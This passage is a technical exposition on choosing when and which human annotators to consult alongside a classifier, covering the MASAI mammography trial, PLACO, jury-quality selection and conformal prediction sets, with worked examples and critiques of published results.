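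Designers can check the formula on held-out inputs that have both a known class and a human label. They group the inputs by predicted gain, then measure how much more accurate the merged labels are than the classifier's in each group. If the measured gain in a group is below $c/C$, the system should stop asking about such inputs. Estimating separate confusion matrices for clear and doubtful inputs addresses the cause of errors in the predicted gain, but needs more labels.

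### A screening trial with real readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden tested a threshold rule on real patients. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this procedure or to standard double reading.

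Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the rule. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software never cleared a scan by itself. These are their interim figures for about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
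|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Over the whole trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group.

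The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish a reduction. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught rather than missed, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both.

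The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which brings the totals of known cancers to about 420 and 355. Two random groups of nearly equal size should have had similar totals, so some of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women, or some of the cancers may never have needed treatment. Lång and colleagues raise the second possibility for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

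The trial also can't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the software didn't only assign readers. It also showed radiologists the risk score for every examination and marked suspicious areas in those scoring 8 to 10. This help may have led to the extra detections, while the saving in readings came mostly from the threshold. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

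Every scan in the trial had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test whether the software could safely decide some scans alone. By the interim figures, leaving scans scored 1 to 7 to the software would have saved about two thirds of the AI group's readings and missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading for each of those six cancers. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, having a radiologist read these scans is worthwhile if finding one such cancer is worth more than 100 hours of the radiologist's time.

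## Choosing a group before anyone has answered

With several annotators available, the system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. An answer that would be very useful on its own may add little once somebody else has answered, so the system has to compare whole groups. Singh and colleagues use a rule that chooses the group after collecting everyone's answers. PLACO, the method of Mallela and colleagues, adapts that rule to choose the group before anyone answers, so the system pays only the people it picks.

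### Choosing after everyone has answered

Suppose annotator $a$ has answered $h_a(x)$. The odds that this answer puts on class $j$ are

$$o_a(j) = \frac{\phi^a_{h_a(x),\,j}}{1 - \phi^a_{h_a(x),\,j}} .$$

According to Singh and colleagues, merging the answers of a group $S$ with the classifier's probabilities gives an accuracy of at least

$$P\left( \prod_{a \in S} o_a(y) > \frac{1 - m_y(x)}{m_y(x)} \right) ,$$

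where $y$ is the true class. The right side of the inequality depends only on the classifier, so they look for the group with the largest product of odds. A product is largest when it contains every factor above 1 and no factor below 1. The true class is unknown, so the algorithm needs a stand-in for it:

1. Compute $o_a(j)$ for every annotator and every class.
2. For each class, multiply together the odds that exceed 1.
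3. Take the class with the largest product as the stand-in, $y^*$.
4. Keep the annotators with $o_a(y^*) > 1$, and merge only their answers with $m(x)$.

The odds exceed 1 when the matrix entry exceeds 0.5. For most competent annotators, only the diagonal entries are that large, so step 4 keeps the people who voted for $y^*$ and drops the rest.

Dropping the annotators who disagree can change the final label. In the running example, the photograph has probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for deer. Suppose three annotators, each right 80% of the time, label it, and two say "deer" and one says "cat". Merging all three answers gives cat a probability of 0.57 and deer 0.38. The greedy rule picks deer as the stand-in and discards the vote for cat, which raises deer to 0.77. If the matrices are right and the errors are independent, cat was the better answer. A large product in step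 2 shows that several people agree on a class, but this is weaker evidence than it looks when the system has removed the people who disagree.

The bound needs the same extra condition as the one-annotator version, and an annotator who answers "cat" to everything violates it. Every entry in the "cat" row of their matrix is 1, so the odds are infinite for every class and the bound gives perfect accuracy, although the answer contains no information. The greedy rule would keep this annotator on every input, which doesn't harm the merged label but wastes money if the annotator's labels cost money.

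Singh and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10H with teams of 5, 10 and 15 simulated people who were all 70% accurate, and with teams of 4, 7 and 13 whose accuracies ranged from 50% to 80%. They compared it with using everybody, with including each person with probability 0.5, and with an impractical version that knows the true class. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) later reported that the greedy rule was about 95.2% accurate on CIFAR-10H with five annotators, about the same as one annotator alone.

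### Why discard an answer at all?

*On Optimality of Jury Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, there is no reason to leave out an annotator the budget covers if the estimates of annotators' accuracy are exact and their answers are independent.

*Cheaper and Better* (2015) studies what happens when the accuracies are only estimates. In each trial, the researchers estimated every worker's accuracy from ten questions with known answers. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in about 35% of such tests, which gives an estimate of 100%. In one experiment, 31 workers answered 75 quiz questions on subjects such as science and history. The researchers added workers in order of estimated accuracy, starting with the highest, and merged the answers by expectation-maximisation. The accuracy of the merged answers first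 rose, then fell as weaker workers joined. Their method for choosing a group scores it by how far its members' accuracy is from guessing, with penalties for size and for uncertain estimates. It usually chose no more than six of 35 workers for a task about the meaning of terms in a sentence, and about nine of 39 for telling two kinds of bird apart. These small groups did as well as much larger ones, and sometimes better.

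Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion using panels of language models as judges. Given a fixed number of labelled examples, calibrating the whole panel usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges. The two results are compatible if the main danger is weighting votes badly, because good weights make a poor annotator nearly harmless. But a system that pays for labels still has to leave some people out, because even harmless answers cost money.

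### How PLACO chooses

Mallela and colleagues first published PLACO (Probabilistic Labeler Assisted Cost Optimization) in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. It keeps the odds and the stand-in class from the earlier rule, but replaces each annotator's real answer with a predicted one.

**Predict each label.** The probability that annotator $a$ will answer $l$ is the sum, over all classes, of the probability of the class times the chance of that answer. The predicted label is the most probable one:

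$$\hat h_a(x) = \arg\max_l \sum_j \phi^a_{lj}\, m_j(x) .$$

For the annotator in the running example, the probabilities are 0.52 for "cat", 0.345 for "dog" and 0.135 for "deer", so the predicted label is "cat". The label predicted for a biased annotator can differ from the classifier's. If the classifier gives cat 0.40 and dog 0.60, the annotator who calls 97% of cats and 30% of dogs "cat" will say "cat" with probability 0.57.

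**Score each annotator.** The score is meant to be a lower bound on the odds that the annotator's real answer will put on the true class. Let $r_a$ be the annotator's lowest accuracy on any class, and suppose the annotator is going to be right. The matrix entry for the real answer is then at least $r_a$. Mallela and colleagues argue that the entry for the predicted label is at most $1 - r_a$, because a column sums to 1. The first entry must therefore exceed the second by at least $2r_a - 1$. Writing

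$$s_a(j) = \phi^a_{\hat h_a(x),\,j} + 2 r_a$$

and putting this into the formula for odds gives the score

$$V_a(x, j) = \frac{s_a(j) - 1}{2 - s_a(j)} \qquad \text{for } 1 < s_a(j) < 2 .$$

The score is $10^9$ if $s_a(j)$ is 2 or more, and $10^{-9}$ if it is 1 or less. For an annotator who will be wrong, the same reasoning gives only a bound of zero or below, so the score is again $10^{-9}$. Nobody knows in advance who will be right, so PLACO treats annotators with an overall accuracy of at least 0.5 as always right and the rest as always wrong.

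**Pick a stand-in for the true class.** This is the class with the largest product of scores over the whole team:

$$y^* = \arg\max_j \prod_a V_a(x, j) .$$

The greedy version selects everyone whose score for $y^*$ is above 1, or the person with the highest score if nobody qualifies. The system then buys labels from the selected people and merges their real answers with $m(x)$ using the usual product rule. The merge doesn't use the predicted labels, so a wrong prediction can lead to a bad choice of people but is never counted as evidence about the input.

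The budgeted version takes logarithms, which turn the product of scores into a sum. With $e_a = 1$ for people the system asks and $e_a = 0$ for the rest, it solves

$$\max_{e} \sum_a e_a \log V_a(x, y^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_a e_a c_a \le B .$$

This is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fill a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are annotators, their weights are their prices, and the limit is the budget for one input. Mallela and colleagues use a standard solver. With 15 annotators, a program could also check all 32,768 groups, including the empty one.

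### A small selection

Suppose three people can label the photograph in the running example. Each of them spreads mistakes evenly over the two wrong classes.

| Annotator | Accuracy on cats | On dogs | On deer | Price | $s$ for cat | Score for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.40 | $10^9$ |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 4 |
| Cora | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.82 |

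The predicted label for all three is "cat", which is also the stand-in class. For Ben, $s = 0.60 + 2 \times 0.60 = 1.80$ and the score is $0.80/0.20 = 4$. For Cora, $s = 0.95 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.45$ and the score is $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. The greedy version therefore asks Ann and Ben, at a total cost of 1.5. With a budget of 1, the budgeted version asks only Ann.

Cora is by far the best of the three at telling cats from dogs, and the classifier has almost ruled out deer. But $r_a$ is her accuracy on her worst class, regardless of what the photograph probably shows, so her low accuracy on deer keeps her out of the group. The knapsack solver wouldn't choose her for this photograph either, because the logarithm of 0.82 is negative.

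### The experiments

Mallela and colleagues tested PLACO on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H with their simulated teams of 5 to 15 people, with individual accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9. Both classifiers were weak. The CIFAR-10H classifier was right on 56.74% of the photographs, and the ImageNet-16H classifier was right on 43.40% of the images. In each of ten runs, every person got a random price between 0 and the number of classes.

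The predicted labels matched the simulated answers 25% to 35% of the time. This was clearly better than choosing a random label, the largest entry in the person's matrix, or the person's most likely response to a class drawn at random from the classifier's top few. But assuming that everyone repeats the classifier's answer would give about the same match rate. If the accuracies average 0.6, a person and the classifier are both right on about $0.567 \times 0.6 = 34\%$ of the CIFAR-10H photographs and $0.434 \times 0.6 = 26\%$ of the ImageNet-16H images, and they also match when they make the same mistake.

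The greedy version was about as accurate as Singh and colleagues' rule and cost much less. Much of the saving comes from the older rule's requirement of paying the whole team for every input. Mallela and colleagues describe the older rule's accuracy as the best possible when everyone's labels are known. The example with two votes for deer shows why it need not be, since merging all the answers would have given the better label. Matching the older rule is a useful result, but higher accuracy may have been possible.

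The budgeted version lost accuracy, especially with small teams. Its budget was only 5% of the highest total price the team could have. For five people and ten classes, that is 2.5, while the average price per person is 5 if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each of the five people would then cost more than the whole budget in about 24% of runs ($0.75^5$), and the classifier would have to work alone throughout those runs. With 15 people, the budget is 7.5 and almost always covers at least one person. Consistent with this, accuracy under the budget improved as teams grew.

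Random prices also make cheap, accurate people fairly common. Mallela and colleagues call random pricing a worst case and expect PLACO to do better if prices depend on accuracy. Its costs seem more likely to rise, though, because if accurate people charge more, a method that selects them will pay above-average prices.

### Who gets chosen

The greedy version adds up the prices of the people it selects but doesn't use those prices to choose them, so it would select Ben whether he charged 0.5 or 500. It also always asks at least one person, so it can't leave an easy photograph to the classifier, which is usually the biggest way to save money. Suppose the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1. Ann's answer can multiply the odds against cat by at most eight and Ben's by at most three. The greedy version buys both labels even though their combined factor of 24 is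 too small to overturn the classifier's answer.

The selection rule is simpler than the formulas suggest. A score above 1 means $s - 1 > 2 - s$, or

$$s_a(y^*) > 1.5 .$$

Since $s$ includes twice the annotator's lowest accuracy, an annotator with accuracy above 0.75 on every class qualifies for every input, regardless of the predicted label or the classifier's confidence. An annotator at 0.25 or below on any class never qualifies, and is chosen only when nobody does. The input can affect whether an annotator qualifies only if their lowest accuracy is between these limits.

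Even for them it often has no effect. If an annotator is equally accurate on every class, spreads mistakes evenly and does better than guessing, their most probable answer is always the classifier's top class. If the whole team is like this, the stand-in is that class too, and $s$ equals three times the annotator's accuracy. The greedy version then asks exactly the people with an accuracy above 0.5 on every input. In a team of seven with accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9, it would always ask the best four.

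The simulated people in the experiments come close to this case, except that their mistakes follow the crowd's. Always asking the more accurate half of the team, whatever the photograph, might have given nearly the same accuracy at nearly the same cost. Mallela and colleagues don't compare PLACO with a fixed team, so their results don't show how much it gains by choosing separately for each input.

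The proof behind the score also has a gap. The entry for the predicted label is at most $1 - r_a$ only if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is the true class, that entry is the same as the one for the real answer, so the difference between them is zero. According to the lemma, the difference for Ann should be at least 0.6. The gap also affects the score. When Ann correctly says "cat", her answer gives odds of 4 for cat. Her score should be no higher than those odds, but it is a billion.

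When the prediction is wrong, the bound holds but isn't useful. A simpler bound, which doesn't require a predicted label, is that an annotator who will be right has odds of at least $r_a/(1 - r_a)$ on the true class, because $r_a$ is their lowest accuracy. The score can't exceed this, since $s - 1$ is then at most $r_a$. If the photograph shows a dog and the prediction for Ann is "cat", her score for dog is 2.33, while the simpler bound is 4.

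The billion is also a problem in the budgeted version. Among evenly skilled people, everyone with an accuracy of two thirds or more gets the same maximum score, so the solver treats 0.70 and 0.95 as equal. With a budget of 2, it would choose two people with an accuracy of 0.70 at a price of 1 each over one person with an accuracy of 0.95 at a price of 2. For the photograph in the running example, the expected accuracy would be 0.82 with the pair and 0.95 with the single annotator.

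The method's weak point is the value it assigns to each group. Despite these objections, the general form of the budgeted problem is sound. It takes prices into account, never exceeds the limit, and can choose nobody when no one is worth asking. The results also hold for the teams and classifiers tested, where paying part of the team gave about the same accuracy as collecting all the labels and then selecting.

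### Choosing by expected accuracy

A better value is the probability that the merged label will be right. The formula for one annotator's $A(x)$ extends to a group $S$ by summing over every combination of answers $i_a$:

$$A_S(x) = \sum_{(i_a)} \max_j \; m_j(x) \prod_{a \in S} \phi^a_{i_a,\,j} .$$

It can then choose the group with the highest $A_S(x)$ that the budget allows, or the one with the lowest total cost, $C(1 - A_S(x)) + \sum_{a \in S} c_a$. With an error cost of 10, the choice among Ann, Ben and Cora looks like this:

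| People asked | Price | Expected accuracy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0.600 | 4.00 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.690 | 3.60 |
| Ann and Ben (PLACO's choice) | 1.5 | 0.841 | 3.09 |
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.820 | 2.80 |
| Ann and Cora | 2.0 | 0.932 | 2.69 |
| Ben and Cora | 1.5 | 0.924 | 2.26 |
| Cora | 1.0 | 0.918 | 1.83 |

Asking all three would cost 2.5 in labels alone, so asking only Cora is the best choice. A team with a specialist like Cora is a hard case for PLACO, but the table also shows a problem for any knapsack formula that gives each person a fixed value. The value of Ann's label depends on whether the system also buys Cora's. Ann alone raises the expected accuracy by 0.22 and Cora alone by 0.32, but together they raise it by only 0.33.

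The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten classes, three annotators give 1,000 combinations and ten annotators give ten billion. Zheng and colleagues, who call this quantity "jury quality", prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for yes-or-no questions, so no known method is fast in every case. For these questions, each vote adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence, the log-odds of that annotator's accuracy. Their approximation rounds these amounts to evenly spaced steps and goes through the annotators one at a time, keeping a table of the possible running totals and their probabilities. The table stays small because many combinations of votes lead to the same total. With at least 200 steps per annotator, the error is provably below one percentage point. For more classes, they sketch a version that keeps several running totals at once. A simpler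 option is to estimate the sum by simulation, which involves repeatedly drawing a true class from $m(x)$, drawing each annotator's answer from their matrix, merging the answers, and counting how often the result is right.

Zheng and colleagues also show that, for a yes-or-no question, a prior probability of 0.70 for "yes" has the same effect on jury quality as an extra person with an accuracy of 0.70. A calibrated classifier can therefore be counted as an extra jury member at no cost. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.95, the odds for that answer are 19 to 1. Two annotators with accuracies of 0.77 and 0.80 have combined odds of only about 13 to 1, so they couldn't overturn the answer even if both disagreed with it, and paying them would leave the expected accuracy at 0.95. PLACO's greedy version would hire both, since both are above 0.75.

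Finding the best group under a budget is easy if everyone charges the same and each person's accuracy is a single number, because the system can take the most accurate people it can afford. When prices differ, Zheng and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even if the expected accuracy of every group is already known, because it contains a version of the knapsack problem. They search with simulated annealing, which adds people or swaps them at random and sometimes accepts a worse group, though less often as the search goes on. They compared the groups it found with the best groups from a full search, using 11 candidates. The expected accuracy of the group it found was within 0.01 percentage points of the best group's in 9,301 of 10,000 runs, and never more than 3 points below.

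In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the candidates answer a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The first four columns are theirs, and the last follows from the accuracies and prices they give.

| Budget | Accuracies of the chosen group | Price | Expected accuracy | Cheaper group with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.60, 0.75 | $5 | 75% | 0.75 alone, $3 |
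| $10 | 0.80, 0.75 | $9 | 80% | 0.80 alone, $6 |
| $15 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 | $14 | 84.5% | none |
| $20 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 | $20 | 86.95% | without the 0.60, $18 |

Three of the four groups include someone whose vote can never change the result. In the $10 group, the person with 0.75 either agrees with the person with 0.80 or is overruled. A method that only has to stay within a budget gains nothing by leaving such people out, so it should break ties in favour of the cheaper group. A method that minimises total cost leaves them out automatically.

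To test whether jury quality predicts real accuracy, Zheng and colleagues collected 20 votes on each of 600 tweets, asking whether the sentiment was positive. The 128 workers had an average accuracy of 0.71. Predicted and actual accuracy stayed close as the number of votes per tweet rose from 3 to 20. But the test favoured the predictions, because the researchers estimated each worker's accuracy from the same answers they were predicting. For the 67 workers who had answered only 20 questions, the estimates would have been much less reliable on new questions. Searching for the best group makes this problem worse, because it tends to pick people whose accuracy has been overestimated.

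## Choosing annotators by the labels still in doubt

In the running example, the classifier gives deer almost no probability, so Cora's poor record on deer hardly matters. The expected-accuracy formula accounts for this, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the size of the group. It takes less computation to list the labels that are still plausible, called a prediction set, and choose people by how well they tell those labels apart. Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

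### Building a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a short recipe for building sets of possible labels. It requires $n$ labeled calibration inputs that the classifier did not train on, and a miscoverage rate $\alpha$, the share of sets allowed to miss the true label.

1. Give each calibration input the score $s_\ell = 1 - m_{y_\ell}(x_\ell)$, which is high when the classifier gave the true class a low probability.
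2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score would be no higher than $\hat q$:

$$\Gamma(x) = \{\, j : m_j(x) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\} .$$

Suppose there are 19 calibration photographs. On the four where the classifier did worst, it gave the true class probabilities of 0.04, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.38, so the four highest scores are 0.96, 0.78, 0.69 and 0.62. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $20 \times 0.90 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, 0.78. The set therefore includes every class with a probability of at least 0.22. The photograph in the running example, with 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for deer, gets the set {cat, dog}. A clear photograph with 0.97 for cat gets {cat}.

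The coverage follows from a ranking argument. If the new photograph is like the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when we rank all 20 scores. It falls in the lowest 18 places with probability 18/20 = 0.90, and in those cases the set contains the true class. In general, if no scores are tied, the coverage lies between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. This holds even for a poor classifier, although its sets are larger.

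"Like the other 19" means exactly that the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define inputs as exchangeable if the whole sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but it fails if the classifier is calibrated on daytime photographs and the prediction sets are then used at night. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is limited by how much the distribution of the scores changes when the new input is swapped with a calibration input, so a small shift lowers coverage only slightly.

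The guarantee is also only an average over inputs. If a little under a quarter of the photographs are blurred, 90% coverage could mean 99% on the clear ones and 60% on the blurred ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, whose score adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the true one. In the running example, the score would be 0.60 if the true class were cat, 0.95 if it were dog and 1.00 if it were deer.

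The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with one label, which are the natural ones to accept without asking an annotator. If half of all inputs get such a set and $\alpha = 0.10$, all the misses could fall in that half, and 20% of the accepted labels would then be wrong.

### Matching a person to the set

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit use the set to decide both whether to ask and whom. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise the system defers to the annotator who is best at separating the labels in the set. The measure is the annotator's accuracy on the part of the confusion matrix that covers those labels. If the classes are equally common, this is

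$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \Gamma(x)} \phi^a_{jj}}{\sum_{i \in \Gamma(x)} \sum_{j \in \Gamma(x)} \phi^a_{ij}} .$$

Ann is right 80% of the time on every class. Cora is right on 95% of cats and dogs but only 25% of deer, so her overall accuracy is 72%. For the set {cat, dog}, Ann scores 1.60/1.80 = 0.89 and Cora scores 1.90/1.95 = 0.97. The system therefore asks Cora, although Ann is better overall. With an error cost of 10 and a label cost of 1, the choice of $\alpha$ has a large effect on this photograph:

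| $\alpha$ | Lowest probability admitted | Set | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | cat, dog, deer | ask Ann | 3.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | cat, dog | ask Cora | 1.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | cat | use the classifier | 4.00 |

The middle row costs almost as little as the best choice under the expected-accuracy formula, which was to ask Cora and merge her answer with the classifier's probabilities (1.83). Choosing the middle row took one threshold and a few additions.

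The shortcut ignores prices, so it would choose Cora even if she charged 100. It also ignores the probabilities inside the set, treating 0.60 against 0.35 the same as 0.75 against 0.23. The score counts only answers within the set, so someone who labels half of all cats and dogs correctly and calls the other half deer gets a perfect score for {cat, dog}. This is harmless only if the annotator has to pick from the set.

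A set with two labels shows that the classifier is uncertain, but not that a person would do better. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* applies conformal prediction to the decision to defer. The resulting set can contain both options, deferring and keeping the classifier's answer, when it is unclear whether the person or the classifier is more likely to be right.

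### Tests against the best worker

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, tested the rule on 9,000 CIFAR-10H photographs with the workers' real answers. For each photograph, the system could choose among the roughly 51 people who had labelled it. These are the accuracies with a variant of the adaptive score that discourages large sets:

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Most accurate worker for every photograph | Most accurate worker when in doubt | Best worker for the set | Photographs sent to the best worker for the set |
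|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.08% | 98.95% | 98.99% | 99.42% | 6,938 |
| VGG-11 | 92.39% | 98.95% | 99.03% | 99.57% | 5,645 |
| DenseNet-161 | 94.08% | 98.95% | 98.98% | 99.37% | 8,614 |

Choosing workers by the set of labels still in doubt led to about 40% to 55% fewer errors than choosing them by overall accuracy. But these results probably overstate how well the rule works, because they assume perfect knowledge of each worker. Each worker gave only 200 labels, so the confusion matrices presumably include the answers being tested. If so, a worker whose matrix shows no cat-dog mistakes can't have made one on the photograph in question, and among 51 people there is usually someone with such a record. When Bary and colleagues estimated the matrices from fewer labels, the rule began to do worse than the most accurate worker at around 15 labels per class, down from the full 20.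 They reply that this baseline also needs hindsight, because nobody knows in advance who the most accurate worker is.

The abstract of that version reports that workload fell by up to a factor of 11. Workload here means the number of questions per person consulted, which fell from 49 to about 4 with VGG-11 because the rule spreads the work over many more people. The total number of labels fell much less, by 37% with VGG-11 and 4% with DenseNet-161.

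The rule added little on ImageNet-16H, where all three classifiers were more accurate than the best annotator. The highest accuracy was 99.40%, compared with 99.14% for the classifier alone, a gain of about half an image on 200 test images. The rule helped more when the available annotators were less accurate. With only the least accurate quarter of the CIFAR-10H workers, its lead over the best of them grew from 0.39 to 3.03 percentage points.

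### Fewer labels than trained methods

The 2026 revision replaces ImageNet-16H with HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset with seven classes. It also compares the rule with models trained to choose the annotator. Accuracy levelled off at about 80 labels per class for each annotator on CIFAR-10H, and at about 10 on HAM10000, with a sharp drop below that. Bary and colleagues therefore used 80 and 20 labels per class, or 800 and 140 per annotator. They used another 700 labels to choose $\alpha$ and the type of score.

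| Dataset | Labels for the matrix | Labels for choosing $\alpha$ and the score | Total per annotator | Trained methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 800 | 700 | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| HAM10000 | 140 | 700 | 840 | 8,000 |

These totals amount to savings of 97% and 89.5%. The paper's figure is "up to 91.3%", presumably based on a different way of counting labels. Some trained methods also need fewer labels. The first version mentions earlier work that used between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples. The rule also cuts training time by two orders of magnitude, and adding an annotator requires only a confusion matrix, without retraining the rest of the system.

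Bary and colleagues claim only that the rule maintains its accuracy when data is scarce, not that it beats trained methods in general. With plenty of answers, a trained model can learn how an annotator's reliability varies within a class, which a confusion matrix can't show. They acknowledge this limitation and give the example of hate speech detection, where an annotator's reliability may depend on the dialect of a post.

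The CIFAR-10H comparison can't show how much this matters, because Bary and colleagues simulated the annotators' answers to the training photographs by sampling from confusion matrices. A rule based on confusion matrices therefore has nearly all the useful information about the annotators, and collecting 50,000 answers is mostly a more expensive way to estimate the same matrices.

### Letting people choose from the set

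The set can also go to the annotators themselves. Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a person should have to choose a label from the set, and Paat and Shen extend this to several people. Their procedure adapts the greedy rule of Singh and colleagues:

1. Every annotator gives a first answer, choosing from all the classes.
2. The system discards anyone whose answer is outside the set. For the others, it computes how strongly the answer points to each label $j$ in the set:

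$$g_a(j) = \frac{\phi^a_{h_a(x),\,j}}{\sum_{k \in \Gamma(x)} \phi^a_{h_a(x),\,k}} .$$

3. For each label, it multiplies together the odds $g_a(j)/(1 - g_a(j))$ that exceed 1. The label with the largest product becomes the stand-in for the true class.
4. It keeps the annotators whose odds for the stand-in exceed 1. They choose again, this time from the set, and the majority wins.

This fixes two problems with the original greedy rule. In the earlier example, two people said "deer" and one said "cat", and the original rule wrongly chose deer. With the set {cat, dog}, the votes for deer no longer count, so the person who said "cat" decides. The rescaling in step 2 also removes an annotator who answers "cat" to everything. If the set has two labels, $g_a = 0.5$ and the odds are exactly 1.

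Paat and Shen compared their method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10H, using 1,000 photographs for calibration and another 1,000 to help estimate the matrices. A single annotator was right about 95.24% of the time.

| Method | People | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 96.29% | 92.70% | 94.41% |
| Kerrigan and colleagues: merge one label | 1 | 97.81% | 97.22% | 97.56% |
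| Straitouri and colleagues: choose from a set | 1 | 97.70% | 96.63% | 97.05% |
| Singh and colleagues: greedy rule | 5 | 95.15% | 95.18% | 95.25% |
| Singh and colleagues: mode approach | 5 | 97.93% | 97.23% | 97.48% |
| Paat and Shen | 5 | 98.48% | 98.48% | 98.10% |

The greedy rule's result is suspiciously low. Five answers and a classifier should do better than one person, and Paat and Shen don't explain why they didn't. The mode approach, which first reduces the five answers to the most common one, is a more credible comparison, and the new method beats it by 0.55 to 1.25 points.

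But selecting annotators this way saves no labels, because everyone answers first and the people selected then answer again. It needs at least four more answers per photograph than merging a single label. Even with ResNet, where the gain over the single label is largest at 1.26 points, those four answers are worth buying only if an error costs more than about 320 times as much as a label ($4/0.0126$).

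The final choices were also simulated, by taking the annotator's confusion matrix, dropping the labels outside the set and rescaling the rest. For example, Ann labels a cat "cat" with probability 0.80 and "dog" with probability 0.10, so given the set {cat, dog} she would choose "cat" with probability 0.89. This implies that when she would otherwise have said "deer", she switches to "cat" eight times as often as to "dog". A real person who sees a deer in a blurred picture might just guess. The simulated choices also depend only on the true class, which makes a majority vote look more reliable than it would be with real annotators.

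There is some evidence that prediction sets help real people. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of equal coverage. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites another in which giving advice as sets raised accuracy. These findings support showing people a set, but they aren't evidence for or against the rule for selecting whose answers count.

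### Setting the miscoverage rate

A lower $\alpha$ makes the sets larger. In the method of Bary and colleagues, more inputs then go to people. In Paat and Shen's, people have more labels to choose from. Paat and Shen varied $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10H with five people:

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Target coverage ($1 - \alpha$) | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.48% | 99% | 1.17 |
| 3% | 97.00% | 97% | 1.01 |
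| 5% | 94.93% | 95% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 92.92% | 93% | 0.94 |

Accuracy is close to $1 - \alpha$ in the last three rows because nobody can choose a label outside the set. An average set size below 1 means that some sets are empty, at least 3% when $\alpha$ is 5%.

In the first row, the sets average 1.17 labels. If few are empty, only about one photograph in six has more than one label in its set. On nearly all the others, the five people's answers can't affect the result. Asking people only when the set has at least two labels would avoid most of the labelling and leave the accuracy almost unchanged.

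In their main tests, Paat and Shen set $\alpha$ much lower, at 0.10% for 1,000 calibration photographs. The formula then puts $\hat q$ in position 1,000, so the one photograph on which the classifier was most wrong determines the size of every set. More calibration data tend to include a worse mistake, which makes the sets larger. With DenseNet, the average set grew from 3.75 of the ten labels with 1,000 photographs to 5.92 with 3,000. Too little data is also a problem, because with only 100 photographs the method was not significantly better than having all five people choose from the set and taking a majority vote.

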